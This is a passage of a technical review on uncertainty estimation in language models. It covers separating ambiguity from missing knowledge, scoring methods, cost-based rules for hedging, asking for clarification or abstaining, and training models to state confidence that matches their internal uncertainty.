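On questions with one right answer, the score is unambiguous, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much of it on that answer. Disagreement among models has the same weakness as spread within one model. If three models each name a different part of the fire triangle, they disagree as much as possible, yet their average nearly matches the reference. The proof doesn't cover hidden states, so the evidence against probes is only experimental.

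The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the MAQA questions have several correct answers rather than several readings. The distance from the reference distribution also penalises harmless behaviour. For example, a model that always answers "heat" is always right, but its distribution is far from the reference. A score can therefore identify wrong answers even if it fails to track this distance.

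### Comparing scores across sources of uncertainty

Goloburda and colleagues, who also started from MAQA, tested wrong answers directly. They used GPT-5 and human checkers to build 539 sets of three related questions. Each set had one question with a single correct answer, one that accepted any of several answers, and one that left out a detail needed to identify the answer. In an example of the third kind from their instructions to GPT-5, "all three of those tournaments" replaces the European Cup, Cup Winners' Cup and UEFA Cup.

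They compared 20 uncertainty scores on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They evaluated each score by its prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much progressively discarding the most uncertain answers improves the quality of the rest. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. The table gives the ratios for four of the scores, averaged over the three models.

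| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Average entropy per token | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Stated probability of being right | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Semantic entropy did almost as well on questions with several right answers as on questions with one, which supports the narrower interpretation of Tomov and colleagues' result. Adding ambiguous questions hurt it more. Having several right answers hurt stated probabilities, but adding ambiguous questions hardly affected them. A developer who chose a score by testing it on ordinary quiz questions could therefore pick one that works badly for users who ask vague questions.

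For ambiguous questions, the graders accepted only a request for clarification or a refusal, and the models gave one in 0% to 3.5% of cases. Nearly every reply therefore counted as wrong, so a score's performance depended partly on whether it was more uncertain for ambiguous questions than for others. The prompt's instruction to provide only the answer in one short sentence probably lowered the clarification rate.

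### Finding the ambiguous phrase

A user can't tell what to clarify from an ambiguity score for a whole question. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the score among phrases. One model marks the ambiguous phrases and another writes possible meanings for each. A model then answers the question under every combination of meanings, and a program calculates how much clarifying each set of phrases reduces the entropy.

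A phrase's contribution to the ambiguity can depend on which other phrases the user has already clarified. Lee and colleagues therefore average its contribution over every order in which the user could clarify the phrases. This average is known in game theory as the *Shapley value*. Suppose clarifying "the city" alone removes 0.6 bits of ambiguity, "the tallest building" alone removes 0.2, and both together remove 1 bit. "The city" contributes 0.6 bits if clarified first and 0.8 if clarified second, so its share is 0.7 bits. The share of "the tallest building" is 0.3 bits, and the two shares add up to the total ambiguity.

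On AmbigQA, the summed score had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.61 for Hou and colleagues' method. The advantage was larger on AmbiEnt (0.78 against 0.55), a set of sentence pairs in which ambiguity affects whether one sentence follows from the other. When GPT-5.4 mini answered the AmbigQA questions instead of GPT-4, Hou and colleagues' method scored slightly higher, at 0.65 against 0.64. They originally reported 0.72 on AmbigQA, so changes in models and prompts matter about as much as the choice between the two methods.

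Lee and colleagues also had a language model play a user who revised the question after seeing the scores. With phrase-level scores, the model changed 5.5 words on average and entropy fell slightly. With the older method's single score, it changed 6.8 words and entropy rose slightly.

The compute required grows quickly, since four phrases with three meanings each require answers to 81 versions. The method also treats the meanings of different phrases as independent. In "The man in the suit walked into the bank", if the man is a bank robber, the bank almost certainly isn't a riverbank, but the method gives that combination the same weight as any other.

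### A range of probabilities

A model may state 50% for each of two answers because both are valid or because it lacks the knowledge to choose between them. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by having the model give a lower and an upper probability for each answer. This range is called an *imprecise probability*, and a wide one indicates that the model has little basis for any particular number.

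They measure the imprecision of the ranges as 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. If a model gives both answers a range of 45% to 55%, the imprecision is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it gives both a range of 10% to 90%, the imprecision is 0.8, although the midpoints are still 50%.

The paper uses the width of the range to measure missing knowledge. For ambiguity, it uses a separate prompt based on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's definition of probability as the fair price of a bet. The model sets a price for a bet on each answer so that the prices add up to one dollar, and the entropy of the prices is the ambiguity score.

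The first test of the two scores used a puzzle with built-in randomness. GPT-5 mini had to use examples to infer a rule for scrambling words, while a program changed random letters to lower case. More random changes raised the entropy of the prices but left the ranges about as wide. With more examples of the rule, GPT-5 mini made errors less often and the ranges narrowed, but its ordinary stated confidence stayed low.

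On MAQA and AmbigQA, the betting score identified questions with more than one right answer better than semantic entropy, Hou and colleagues' ambiguity term, or a direct question about ambiguity. Some of this advantage may come from the prompt, which includes a reminder to consider alternative readings. The test also used the same label for questions with several readings and questions with several correct answers, so it doesn't show that the score can tell them apart.

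On unambiguous questions, the ranges predicted Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors better than a single stated number did (AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.67 to 0.73), but they made almost no difference for GPT-5. On ambiguous questions, multiplying the range score by the betting score predicted errors better than the alternatives did, although the test counted only one of the valid answers as correct.

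Both scores are also forms of stated confidence. They let a model express doubt in more detail, but a model can state a range of 45% to 55% and still give the same answer every time. Someone would have to check the ranges against repeated answers before treating them as a report of internal uncertainty.

### When one model supplies both readings and answers

The readings a model can list depend on what it has learned. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish *world ambiguity*, the number of correct answers a question allows, from *model ambiguity*, the number of those answers that a particular model can reach. A model that never learned about the 2016 *Jungle Book* can give only one answer. On AmbigQA, larger models generally reached more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full number.

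Missing knowledge can therefore hide ambiguity or be mistaken for it. A model that knows little about a subject may invent a second film and a voice actor for it, or change a weakly held answer simply because the clarification added text. The decomposition would count that change as ambiguity, since it uses the same formula as susceptibility. One possible control is to add text that doesn't affect the meaning. If the answers change just as much, the clarifications have revealed a weakly held answer rather than a second reading.

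Tang and colleagues' method, CircleClar, filters out some invented readings. It asks a model several times to list all plausible answers, then has it write a clarified question for each answer. The model then answers each clarified question from scratch, and the original answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. This check removed many invalid answers, especially for smaller models. In seven of twelve tests, CircleClar's final lists were a closer match to the valid answers each model could reach than the other methods' lists were.

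The number of answers left on the list was also the best overall guide to whether a model could reach more than one valid answer. Most earlier ambiguity scores were close to chance at this because they were built to detect ambiguity in the question itself. But CircleClar can't remove a false answer that the model gives consistently, so an invented film would stay on the list if the model always gave it the same invented cast.

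Taking the readings from another model, a search engine or a person would reduce the dependence on one model's knowledge. Another option is to measure missing knowledge separately, as Taparia and colleagues do by comparing the answers of several adapted versions of the same model. If the question is still ambiguous, though, the versions may disagree because each answers a different valid reading, so Tomov and colleagues' objection applies. The comparison is more informative after someone has fixed the reading.

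Whether one model can make the separation alone depends on the kind of ambiguity. "Of which tribe was this chief?" lacks a name, and a model can notice that without knowing anything about chiefs. But to recognise that *The Jungle Book* could mean either of two films, a model has to know about both. For questions of this second kind, an ambiguity score of 0 can mean either that the question is clear or that the model doesn't know the other reading.

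The Matthau question may be of this kind. Asking Gemma separately about each reading of "first movie" would test this. If it named different films for different readings, ambiguity could explain the error. If it answered "The Gangster" every time, the ambiguity and the remaining entropy would both be 0, and the decomposition would not detect the error.

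## Combining the three scores to decide when to hedge

Once a program has estimated error, susceptibility and ambiguity for a question, the model still has to choose whether to answer plainly, hedge, ask what the user meant or abstain. No published rule appears to turn all three scores into that choice, so this section constructs one, using made-up penalties for illustration. The underlying idea is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by Chow.

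### What each action costs

Suppose a plain answer costs nothing if it is right and 10 if it is wrong. A hedge costs 1, because the reader has to check or discount the answer, plus 4 if the answer is wrong. That total of 5 is lower than 10 because a warned reader is less likely to act on the error. Abstaining always costs 3. If $e$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, the expected costs are

$$\text{plain} = 10e \qquad \text{hedge} = 1 + 4e \qquad \text{abstain} = 3$$

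A plain answer has a lower expected loss than a hedge when $10e < 1 + 4e$, which means $e < 1/6$. A hedge has a lower expected loss than abstaining when $1 + 4e < 3$, which means $e < 1/2$. So the model should answer plainly when the error chance $e$ is below 1/6, hedge between 1/6 and 1/2, and abstain above 1/2. Without the option to hedge, it should switch from answering to abstaining at $e = 0.3$, where both have an expected loss of 3, compared with 2.2 for a hedge.

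Hedging is worthwhile only if readers take it into account. Suppose they mostly ignore hedges, so that the penalty for a hedged error is 9 instead of 5. Hedging is then better than a plain answer only when $e$ is above 1/2, and in that range abstaining is better than both. With the other penalties unchanged, hedging is never the best action once the penalty for a hedged error exceeds about 7.7.

### When a clarifying question pays

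Suppose a clarifying question carries a penalty of 1, after which the model takes the action with the lowest expected penalty given the user's reply. At an error chance of 0.5, hedging and abstaining each have an expected penalty of 3. If the doubt comes from ambiguity, as with the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the error chance might fall to 0.05 once the user names the film. A plain answer then has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the total is 1.5, which is 1.5 less than hedging or abstaining without asking. If the doubt comes from missing knowledge, as with the actor who voiced Gomez, the user's reply leaves the error chance at 0.5 and the total is 4, which is 1 more than without asking.

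Asking can be worthwhile even when it is uncertain which case applies. If $q$ is the probability that the doubt comes from ambiguity, asking has an expected loss of $1 + 0.5q + 3(1 - q)$, which is below 3 when $q$ is above 0.4. The error chance is 0.5 in both cases, so estimating $q$ requires separate evidence of ambiguity. When the error chance is below 0.1, asking is never worthwhile, because a plain answer has a lower expected loss than the question alone.

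On real questions, clarification may reduce errors much less than in this example. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested six models on AmbigQA, grading each answer against one reading a user might have meant. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.1% of questions correctly with the original wording and 68.7% with the annotators' clarified wording. Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1% to 33.7%, because it often lacked the facts needed to answer under any reading.

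Just over half of these questions were ambiguous, so Gemini's error rate on the ambiguous ones fell by about 17 points. With the penalties above, that drop is worth about 1.7 if the model would otherwise have answered plainly, which is more than the penalty for asking a question, but only about 0.7 if it would otherwise have hedged.

A sum of the three scores can't separate questions the model should ask the user to clarify from those where it should hedge or abstain. Suppose that, on a common scale, the snake question has an estimated error of 0.5, an ambiguity of 0.4 and a susceptibility of 0, while the Gomez question has 0.5, 0 and 0.4. Both sum to 0.9, but the model should ask for clarification on the snake question and hedge or abstain on the Gomez question. Different weights would separate these two questions but create ties between others, and the questions that need clarification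 don't all fall within a single range of the total.

Yona and colleagues similarly argue that a good hedge must name the source of the doubt, because "It depends on what you meant by X" and "I do not recall X" call for different actions from the reader. They also mention doubt about how the model's developers want it to behave, which none of the three scores measures.

### Checking ambiguity first

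A *gate* keeps information that adding the scores together would lose. It checks ambiguity first, and the model asks a clarifying question if one seems likely to help. Otherwise, a program estimates the probability of error and applies the thresholds of 1/6 and 1/2. If nobody is available to reply, the model can answer using the most likely interpretation and say which one it assumed.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, compared a gate with a weighted penalty. The gate mixes two error predictors, one trained for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones, according to the predicted chance that the question is ambiguous. The penalty adds a fixed multiple of the predicted ambiguity to the output of a single error predictor. They fitted both on correctness labels and ambiguity labels, so neither method can be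 fitted this way without labels.

The table gives their prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3-14B, where 0 is no better than random. NCQA is a small set of yes-or-no questions, many with conflicting evidence.

| Dataset and scores used | No ambiguity information | Gate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.508 |
| AmbigQA, all six scores | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.562 |
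| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| TriviaQA, all six scores | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.813 |
| NCQA, semantic entropy | 0.086 | 0.533 | −0.545 |
| NCQA, all six scores | 0.499 | 0.577 | 0.534 |

The two methods are close on AmbigQA and TriviaQA, and the gains are small once the predictor has all six scores. On NCQA with semantic entropy, the gate helped a lot, while the penalty made the ordering much worse than random. The graders accepted either answer to an ambiguous NCQA question, so ambiguous questions were the safe ones to answer. A gate can learn that ambiguity means something different in each dataset, but a fixed penalty shifts the score of every ambiguous question in the same direction. The NCQA results are rough because the dataset had only 234 training and 100 test questions.

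Ambiguity may explain only part of the improvement. When the gate used the true ambiguity labels instead of predicted ones, semantic entropy's ratio rose to only 0.471 on AmbigQA and 0.673 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded prediction carries more information than a yes-or-no label. Another possible explanation is that their ambiguity predictor also picks up which questions are hard. It was weak at predicting ambiguity, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

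### Averaging over the contexts a user might supply

Susceptibility enters because users don't all supply the same context. One user rewords the question, another mentions a different film and a third objects to the first answer, and the reply may change each time. If context $c$ comes up with probability $\pi_c$ and the model's reply there has an error chance of $e_c$, the average is

$$\bar{e} = \sum_c \pi_c\, e_c$$

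Suppose the chance of error is 0.1 when a question is worded neutrally and 0.5 when the wording hints at another answer. If the two wordings are equally common, the average is 0.3, so the model should hedge. Testing only the neutral wording would give 0.1, and the model would answer without hedging.

Expected loss is linear in $e$, so the average error is enough to compare actions chosen in advance, and susceptibility shouldn't be added to it. An answer with an error chance of 0.3 in both contexts has the same expected loss as one with 0.1 in one context and 0.5 in the other, although only the second answer is susceptible. High susceptibility is more useful as a warning that an error chance measured in one context may not hold in another.

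A more cautious developer could use the worst error chance instead of the average. In the example that is 0.5, which is at the threshold for abstaining. The list of contexts then has to be short and realistic, because some text can change almost any answer and the model would otherwise abstain on everything. The list should also leave out good evidence, which ought to change the answer.

This approach could catch some confident errors, such as Gemma's answer "The Gangster". Suppose Gemma gave that title after half of a set of harmless contexts and "The Kentuckian" after the rest. If the question has one right answer, at most one of the titles is right, so the average error over those contexts is at least 0.5. If Gemma gave "The Gangster" after every context, its susceptibility would be 0 and the rule would miss the error.

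### Counting the same doubt twice

The three scores overlap, so adding them counts some uncertainty twice. The snake question has a total entropy of 1 bit, all of it from ambiguity. Adding its ambiguity score of 1 bit to that total gives 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the Gomez question. The snake question then looks twice as doubtful, even though one reply from the user would settle it. Susceptibility also overlaps with estimated error, because the same push moves an unsure model's probabilities further than a confident model's.

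It is hard to design scores that separate the sources of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) had models rephrase a question, clarify it, answer it and then check the answer. They computed a score from each stage. Their knowledge score is the entropy of the checked answers, and their score for slips made while answering is the difference between the first answers and the checked ones, so both scores depend on the checked answers. They acknowledge that the sources may not separate completely.

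On three datasets, the knowledge score identified questions that models often got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96. The score for slips reached 0.84 on math problems, while the ambiguity score stayed near chance. Few of the questions were ambiguous, so that last result doesn't show much about how well the score works on ambiguous ones. The ambiguity score also measures only how much a model changed the question when clarifying it, not whether the change led to a different answer.

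Splitting the error chance into stages avoids the double count. If $m$ is the chance that the model misreads the question and $w$ is the chance that it errs after reading it correctly, then

$$e = m + (1 - m)\,w$$

This formula treats every misread question as an error. With $m = 0.47$ and $w = 0.05$, the total is 0.50. But $w$ has to be estimated only on correctly read questions. Estimating it on all questions would give about 0.50, and the formula would then count the misreadings twice and return 0.74. As a result, the model would abstain on a question when it could have asked for clarification.

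*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this formula on a different kind of task, in which an 8-billion-parameter model inferred people's intentions from social media posts that combined video and text. In half the cases, the researchers paired the video with similar but wrong text, which stands in for misreading. They used labels to convert an input score and a model score into probabilities, then combined the two in several ways.

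| Combination | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.801 | 0.260 |
| Formula, with $w$ fitted on all inputs | 0.804 | 0.120 |
| Formula, with $w$ fitted on matched inputs only | 0.806 | 0.059 |

All three rank the outputs about equally well, but their probabilities differ greatly. The sum's probabilities are too low because it averages the chances of two failures, and that average is lower than the chance that at least one occurs. If half the inputs are mismatched and the model errs on half of the rest, 75% of outputs are unreliable, but the average is only 50%. Recalibrating the sum would probably fix most of this, though it would take more labels. Fitting $w$ on matched inputs removes the double count and halves the remaining ECE.

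Most of the ranking performance came from detecting mismatched inputs, which alone had an AUROC of 0.790. On matched inputs, Gao and colleagues' model score had an AUROC of only 0.631, and semantic entropy was no better than guessing. The study therefore supports the method of combining the scores more than the scores themselves.

### Thresholds need probabilities

The thresholds of 1/6 and 1/2 apply to error probabilities, but a score computed without correctness labels gives only a ranking unless someone adds an assumption about how scores relate to errors. For example, ten answers that split into groups of 7, 2 and 1 can score 0.30, 0.35 or 0.73, depending on the method. The model would hedge at either of the first two scores but abstain at the third.

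Adding the scores with weights has the same problem. Half a bit of susceptibility and a 30% chance of error are in different units, so their sum is meaningless until someone decides what chance of error is equivalent to half a bit.

A ranking is still enough when the developer has already decided how many answers to hedge or how many questions to ask. The model can then hedge the most doubtful fifth of its answers, or ask about the ten most ambiguous requests in a batch. The developer can't determine from the scores whether a fifth is the right share.

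### Rules that need no labels

Some recent systems choose an action without fitting anything on labels. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted LLM agents to report two scores at each step, one for their confidence in their next action and one for how underspecified the user's request was. The agent had to ask for clarification if the second score reached 0.5, so the decision to ask relied only on stated scores.

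Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. The measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that it caught. On household tasks, the two-number prompt raised F1 by 73% over a prompt asking for one confidence score, and by 36% over a version of that prompt that also showed past scores. The gain may come partly from the explicit rule for asking, which the other prompts lacked.

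Results also varied by model. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 caught 83% of the incomplete requests, and 69% of its questions were needed. GPT-5.1 caught 11%, and only 27% of its questions were needed, which is worse than asking at random. GPT-5.1's stated confidence in its actions was also far too high, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.66 across the benchmarks. Average task success over all the benchmarks was slightly lower with the two-number prompt (27.0%) than with the simplest prompt (28.6%).

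Baan and colleagues used sampled answers instead of stated confidence. They put ten of a model's answers back into its prompt and told it to use them to decide whether to answer, ask a question or abstain. Another model played the user and replied to any questions. They trained nothing, but they used labels to pick the best of three prompts for each model. With the best prompt, accuracy on the questions the models chose to answer rose by 18.5 points on average. That figure doesn't count abstentions, so it doesn't show whether the total penalty fell.

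The models were good at deciding when to abstain. Qwen3-8B's ordinary answers were right 57% of the time on questions it chose to answer directly and 9% of the time on those where it chose to abstain. The models were much worse at deciding when to ask for clarification. Between 55% and 64% of the questions where they asked for it were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly.

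The models sometimes wrongly attributed their conflicting answers to an ambiguity in the question. For example, when the ten answers named different actors for one role, the model's explanation might be that there were several versions of the film. The user's reply can't help much in such cases. Clarification reduced answer entropy by 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but by only 1.7% for the small OLMo3-7B.

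*CLAIM*, a 2026 paper by Yang, Zhao and Dou, describes a rule that uses two kinds of evidence to guard against some of these mistakes. Several models answer the request, and a program groups their answers and computes the entropy across the groups. Another model judges whether the request leaves out something essential. If the entropy and the judgment disagree, a further model decides. To choose a question to ask the user, the program simulates a reply to each candidate and picks the one that reduces the entropy most.

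The entropy a question removes is a sensible measure of its value when nobody can measure error, but it doesn't measure how much harm the question prevents. A question could cut the entropy from 2 bits to 1 and still leave the model split evenly between two answers. The threshold of 0.45 for asking also isn't based on how harmful an error would be. With natural logarithms, the entropy exceeds it even if only one model out of five gives a different answer.

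### How many right answers abstention discards

Even with almost perfect calibration, a model that can only answer or abstain withholds many correct answers. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, a quarter of the answers were wrong, and the model withheld its least confident ones until errors made up 5% of all questions. The last column of the table adds the resulting penalty at the rates used here, 10 for each remaining error and 3 for each abstention.

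| AUROC | Right answers withheld | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 2.27 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | about 1.73 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | under 1.21 |

Under strict abstention with a typical score, whose AUROC is 0.71, the model answers only about 41% of the questions and gets 12% of those wrong. Hedging every answer needs no score and would incur a penalty of 2.00 per question. Strict abstention is therefore worse than hedging everything at an AUROC of 0.71, but better at 0.85.

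Using all three actions, with thresholds of 1/6 and 1/2, gives an average penalty of about 1.86 on the simulated scores at an AUROC of 0.71. This is only 7% below the penalty for hedging every answer, so a score this weak adds little. The difference is probably larger in practice, because readers who see a hedge on every answer will start to ignore it.

### Hedges in the wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how hedges affect people's decisions. Its 210 participants read recorded puzzle games in which a person described a piece and GPT-4.1 chose and placed one. They read the model's message and decided whether to accept the move or intervene. One group, which could also see the board, accepted 65% of right moves and 30% of wrong ones. The other four groups couldn't, and each read a different version of the messages.

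| Version of the messages | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges triggered by entropy | 60% | 50% |

Describing the piece helped because participants could compare the description with the instruction. Hedging on about half of the errors, and on no correct moves, helped further, but the researchers had to know which moves were wrong to place those hedges. The version that a real system could use hedged when the model's reported probabilities over the pieces were spread out enough. The researchers still used labels to set the threshold for this version, so that hedges appeared about as often as errors.

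Of the 42 moves marked with entropy-triggered hedges, 29 were wrong (69%), which is only slightly more than the error rate of about 64% across all moves in the study. The experiment therefore tested hedges placed almost at random, and hedges based on a better score could work better. Participants were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

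Poelitz and colleagues conclude that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good, but whether they do depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong move compared with refusing a move. Per 100 moves, the entropy-triggered hedges led to about 4 fewer wrong moves and about 7 fewer right moves being accepted than the description alone. The hedges still come out slightly ahead if accepting a wrong move carries a penalty of 10 and refusing a move carries a penalty of 3, but not if refusing a right move is nearly as bad as accepting a wrong one.

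The study's results can also be used to roughly check the assumption that a hedge halves the harm from an error. When an entropy-triggered hedge accompanied a wrong move, participants accepted the move 41% of the time, compared with 57% without the hedge. If harm falls in the same proportion, the harm from a hedged error is about 7.2 instead of 5. Hedging would then be the best action only when the chance of error is between about 0.26 and 0.32.

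In separate tests, vaguer instructions raised both the errors and the entropy of the reported probabilities. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the entropy, because the model moved its confidence onto a single wrong piece. A gate that relies on this entropy would ask for clarification when an instruction is vague, such as "the pink piece", but not when pieces look alike.

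### Letting the model apply the costs

Developers could tell the model how its answers will be scored instead of using the outside program. Moon tested a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues had proposed for prompts. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns $t$, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $t$. The main test covered 12 open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

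The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At $t = 0.75$, adding a line that told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase in $t$ lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more often at a higher threshold.

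A poor sense of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this. Moon also showed models a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely changed how often they abstained as the threshold rose. Frontier models may respond more to the threshold. Moon cites Kalai and colleagues' finding that four of them abstained more as $t$ rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

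A program outside the model will at least apply the threshold consistently. Moon tested a program that released an answer only when P(True) was above $t$. With raw P(True) at $t = 0.75$, the average score was 0.65, worse than the 0.75 a model would get by always abstaining. After Moon recalibrated P(True) on labels from the same questions, the score rose to about 0.76. At $t = 0.5$, the models answered 46% of the questions under the recalibrated rule, and 71% of those answers were right. They answered only 7% of the questions under the "I abstain" prompt.

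Those gains depended on labels from similar questions. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at $t = 0.75$, the program released 29% of the answers and again scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

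## Teaching a model to state its internal uncertainty

A program outside the model can decide when to hedge, but it has to estimate confidence again for every question. With repeated sampling, that means running the model about ten times per answer. Training could make the extra runs unnecessary by teaching the model to state in one reply the confidence that the program would have estimated from ten.

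Developers usually train stated confidence by grading a model's answers against known ones. Without grades, they need a target derived from the model itself, and the obvious candidate is agreement between its sampled answers. If seven in ten answers to the Gomez question name John Astin, the target for that answer is 70%, or a hedge that readers take to mean about 70%. Developers can set this target without knowing who voiced Gomez. However, several methods built around a model's own confidence still need correctness labels at some stage.

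### Better prompts

The lightest intervention changes only the prompt. In *MetaFaith*, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes an instruction that the model reads before each question. The instruction describes an assistant with a keen sense of its own certainty and gives examples of hedges. These instructions raised a model's average cMFG (faithfulness averaged over levels of internal confidence) by up to 0.24 compared with a plain request to express uncertainty. They worked across ten datasets, ranging from trivia to math, and accuracy stayed close to what it was with the plain request.

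*MetaFaith* attributes the improvement to the description of self-awareness, but much of it came from the example hedges. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the plain request, about 0.69 with the example hedges alone, and 0.75 with the full instruction. Across the four models compared, the examples account for roughly half to three quarters of the gain. Hedging every answer moderately can also score 0.75, so these results don't establish that the models hedged more when they were less certain.

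### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model without correctness labels. They sampled ten of its answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. For each answer, a program calculated the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it and chose a matching hedge, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70. Another model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers trained the original model on the hedged answers.

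Suppose the ten replies about Gomez split 7, 2 and 1. Each "John Astin" reply agrees with six of the other nine, or 0.67, so the reply becomes "It is likely that John Astin voiced Gomez". Each "Ted Cassidy" reply agrees with only one, or 0.11, which corresponds to "almost impossible" in the table. All ten sentences go into the training data, because keeping the answers in their original proportions should teach the model to hedge without changing how often it names each actor. As a side effect, the model learns to give answers it calls almost impossible. After training, one model answered a question about a film by naming a director and saying he was unlikely to have directed it.

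The method raised the cMFG of OLMo 2 13B on PopQA from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with only 0.58 from prompting the model to hedge. With the same method, two smaller models reached 0.71 and 0.79. The gain carried over to Natural Questions (0.76) and TriviaQA (0.77), which also contain short factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, under a lenient measure that accepted any reply containing the reference answer, even one describing that answer as impossible. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) also aligns stated confidence with internal confidence, without regard to whether answers are right.

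### Targets that bring in correctness

CogAlign, a method that Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, also starts from ten sampled answers. But it counts how many match a reference answer, so it isn't label-free. If $a$ is the share of right answers, $u$ the share of replies such as "I don't know", and $h$ the entropy of the remaining answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the target is

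$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 0.25\,(1-u)(1-h) & \text{if } a = 0 \\ a + 0.25\,(1-a)\,h & \text{if } a > 0 \end{cases}$$

In the second case, $h$ also covers the "I don't know" replies. The target is 0.72 for the 7–2–1 split on Gomez. Gemma answers "The Gangster" every time, so a faithful model would state a confidence near 1, but the target is 0.25. The target depends somewhat on consistency but mostly on accuracy.

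Li and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The reward was higher when the stated confidence was close to the target, with a bonus for right answers. On the two datasets used in training, average ECE fell from 26.5% to 7.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 27.3% to 7.8% for Mistral 7B, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. On four other datasets, ECE fell from 19–41% to 3–14%, and accuracy dropped by at most about one point. These figures don't measure whether the stated confidence matches the models' consistency.

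One of their variants used semantic entropy as the target and still achieved most of the improvement, with an ECE of 11.5% for Llama and 15.4% for Mistral. They measured 9.8% and 15.3% for *Rewarding Doubt*, which uses a logarithmic score to reward calibration against known answers. These similar results suggest that a target based on the spread of answers can provide much of the benefit of labels, although the variant probably kept the bonus for right answers.

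Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took the target confidence from a probe that reads a reasoning model's hidden state just before the final answer. They trained the probe on graded answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, so this method needs labels too. They sampled reasoning traces from the model, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and discarded traces whose wording clashed with the new number. In one trace, the model wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence, and their program changed both mentions of 85 to 66. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited traces.

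They repeated the procedure with other targets, so this is the most direct comparison of labelled and unlabelled signals. The table gives the ECE of the resulting models' stated confidence. "Other" is the average over three more sets of factual questions.

| Source of the target | Labels needed | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B, other | Ministral 3 8B, TriviaQA | Ministral 3 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
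| None (original model) | – | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Share of samples that were right | Yes | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.123 | 0.251 |
| Agreement between samples | No | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.052 | 0.169 |
| Probe score for each trace | Yes | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.029 | 0.140 |
| Probe score averaged over a question | Yes | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.031 | 0.089 |

Agreement between samples did better than the share of right answers in three of the four columns, even though ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. So labels are not always the better target. The probe did better than both. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the probe's score coming from the model's own hidden state, which lets the model learn to reproduce the score on new questions. The share of right answers also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise that part question by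 question.

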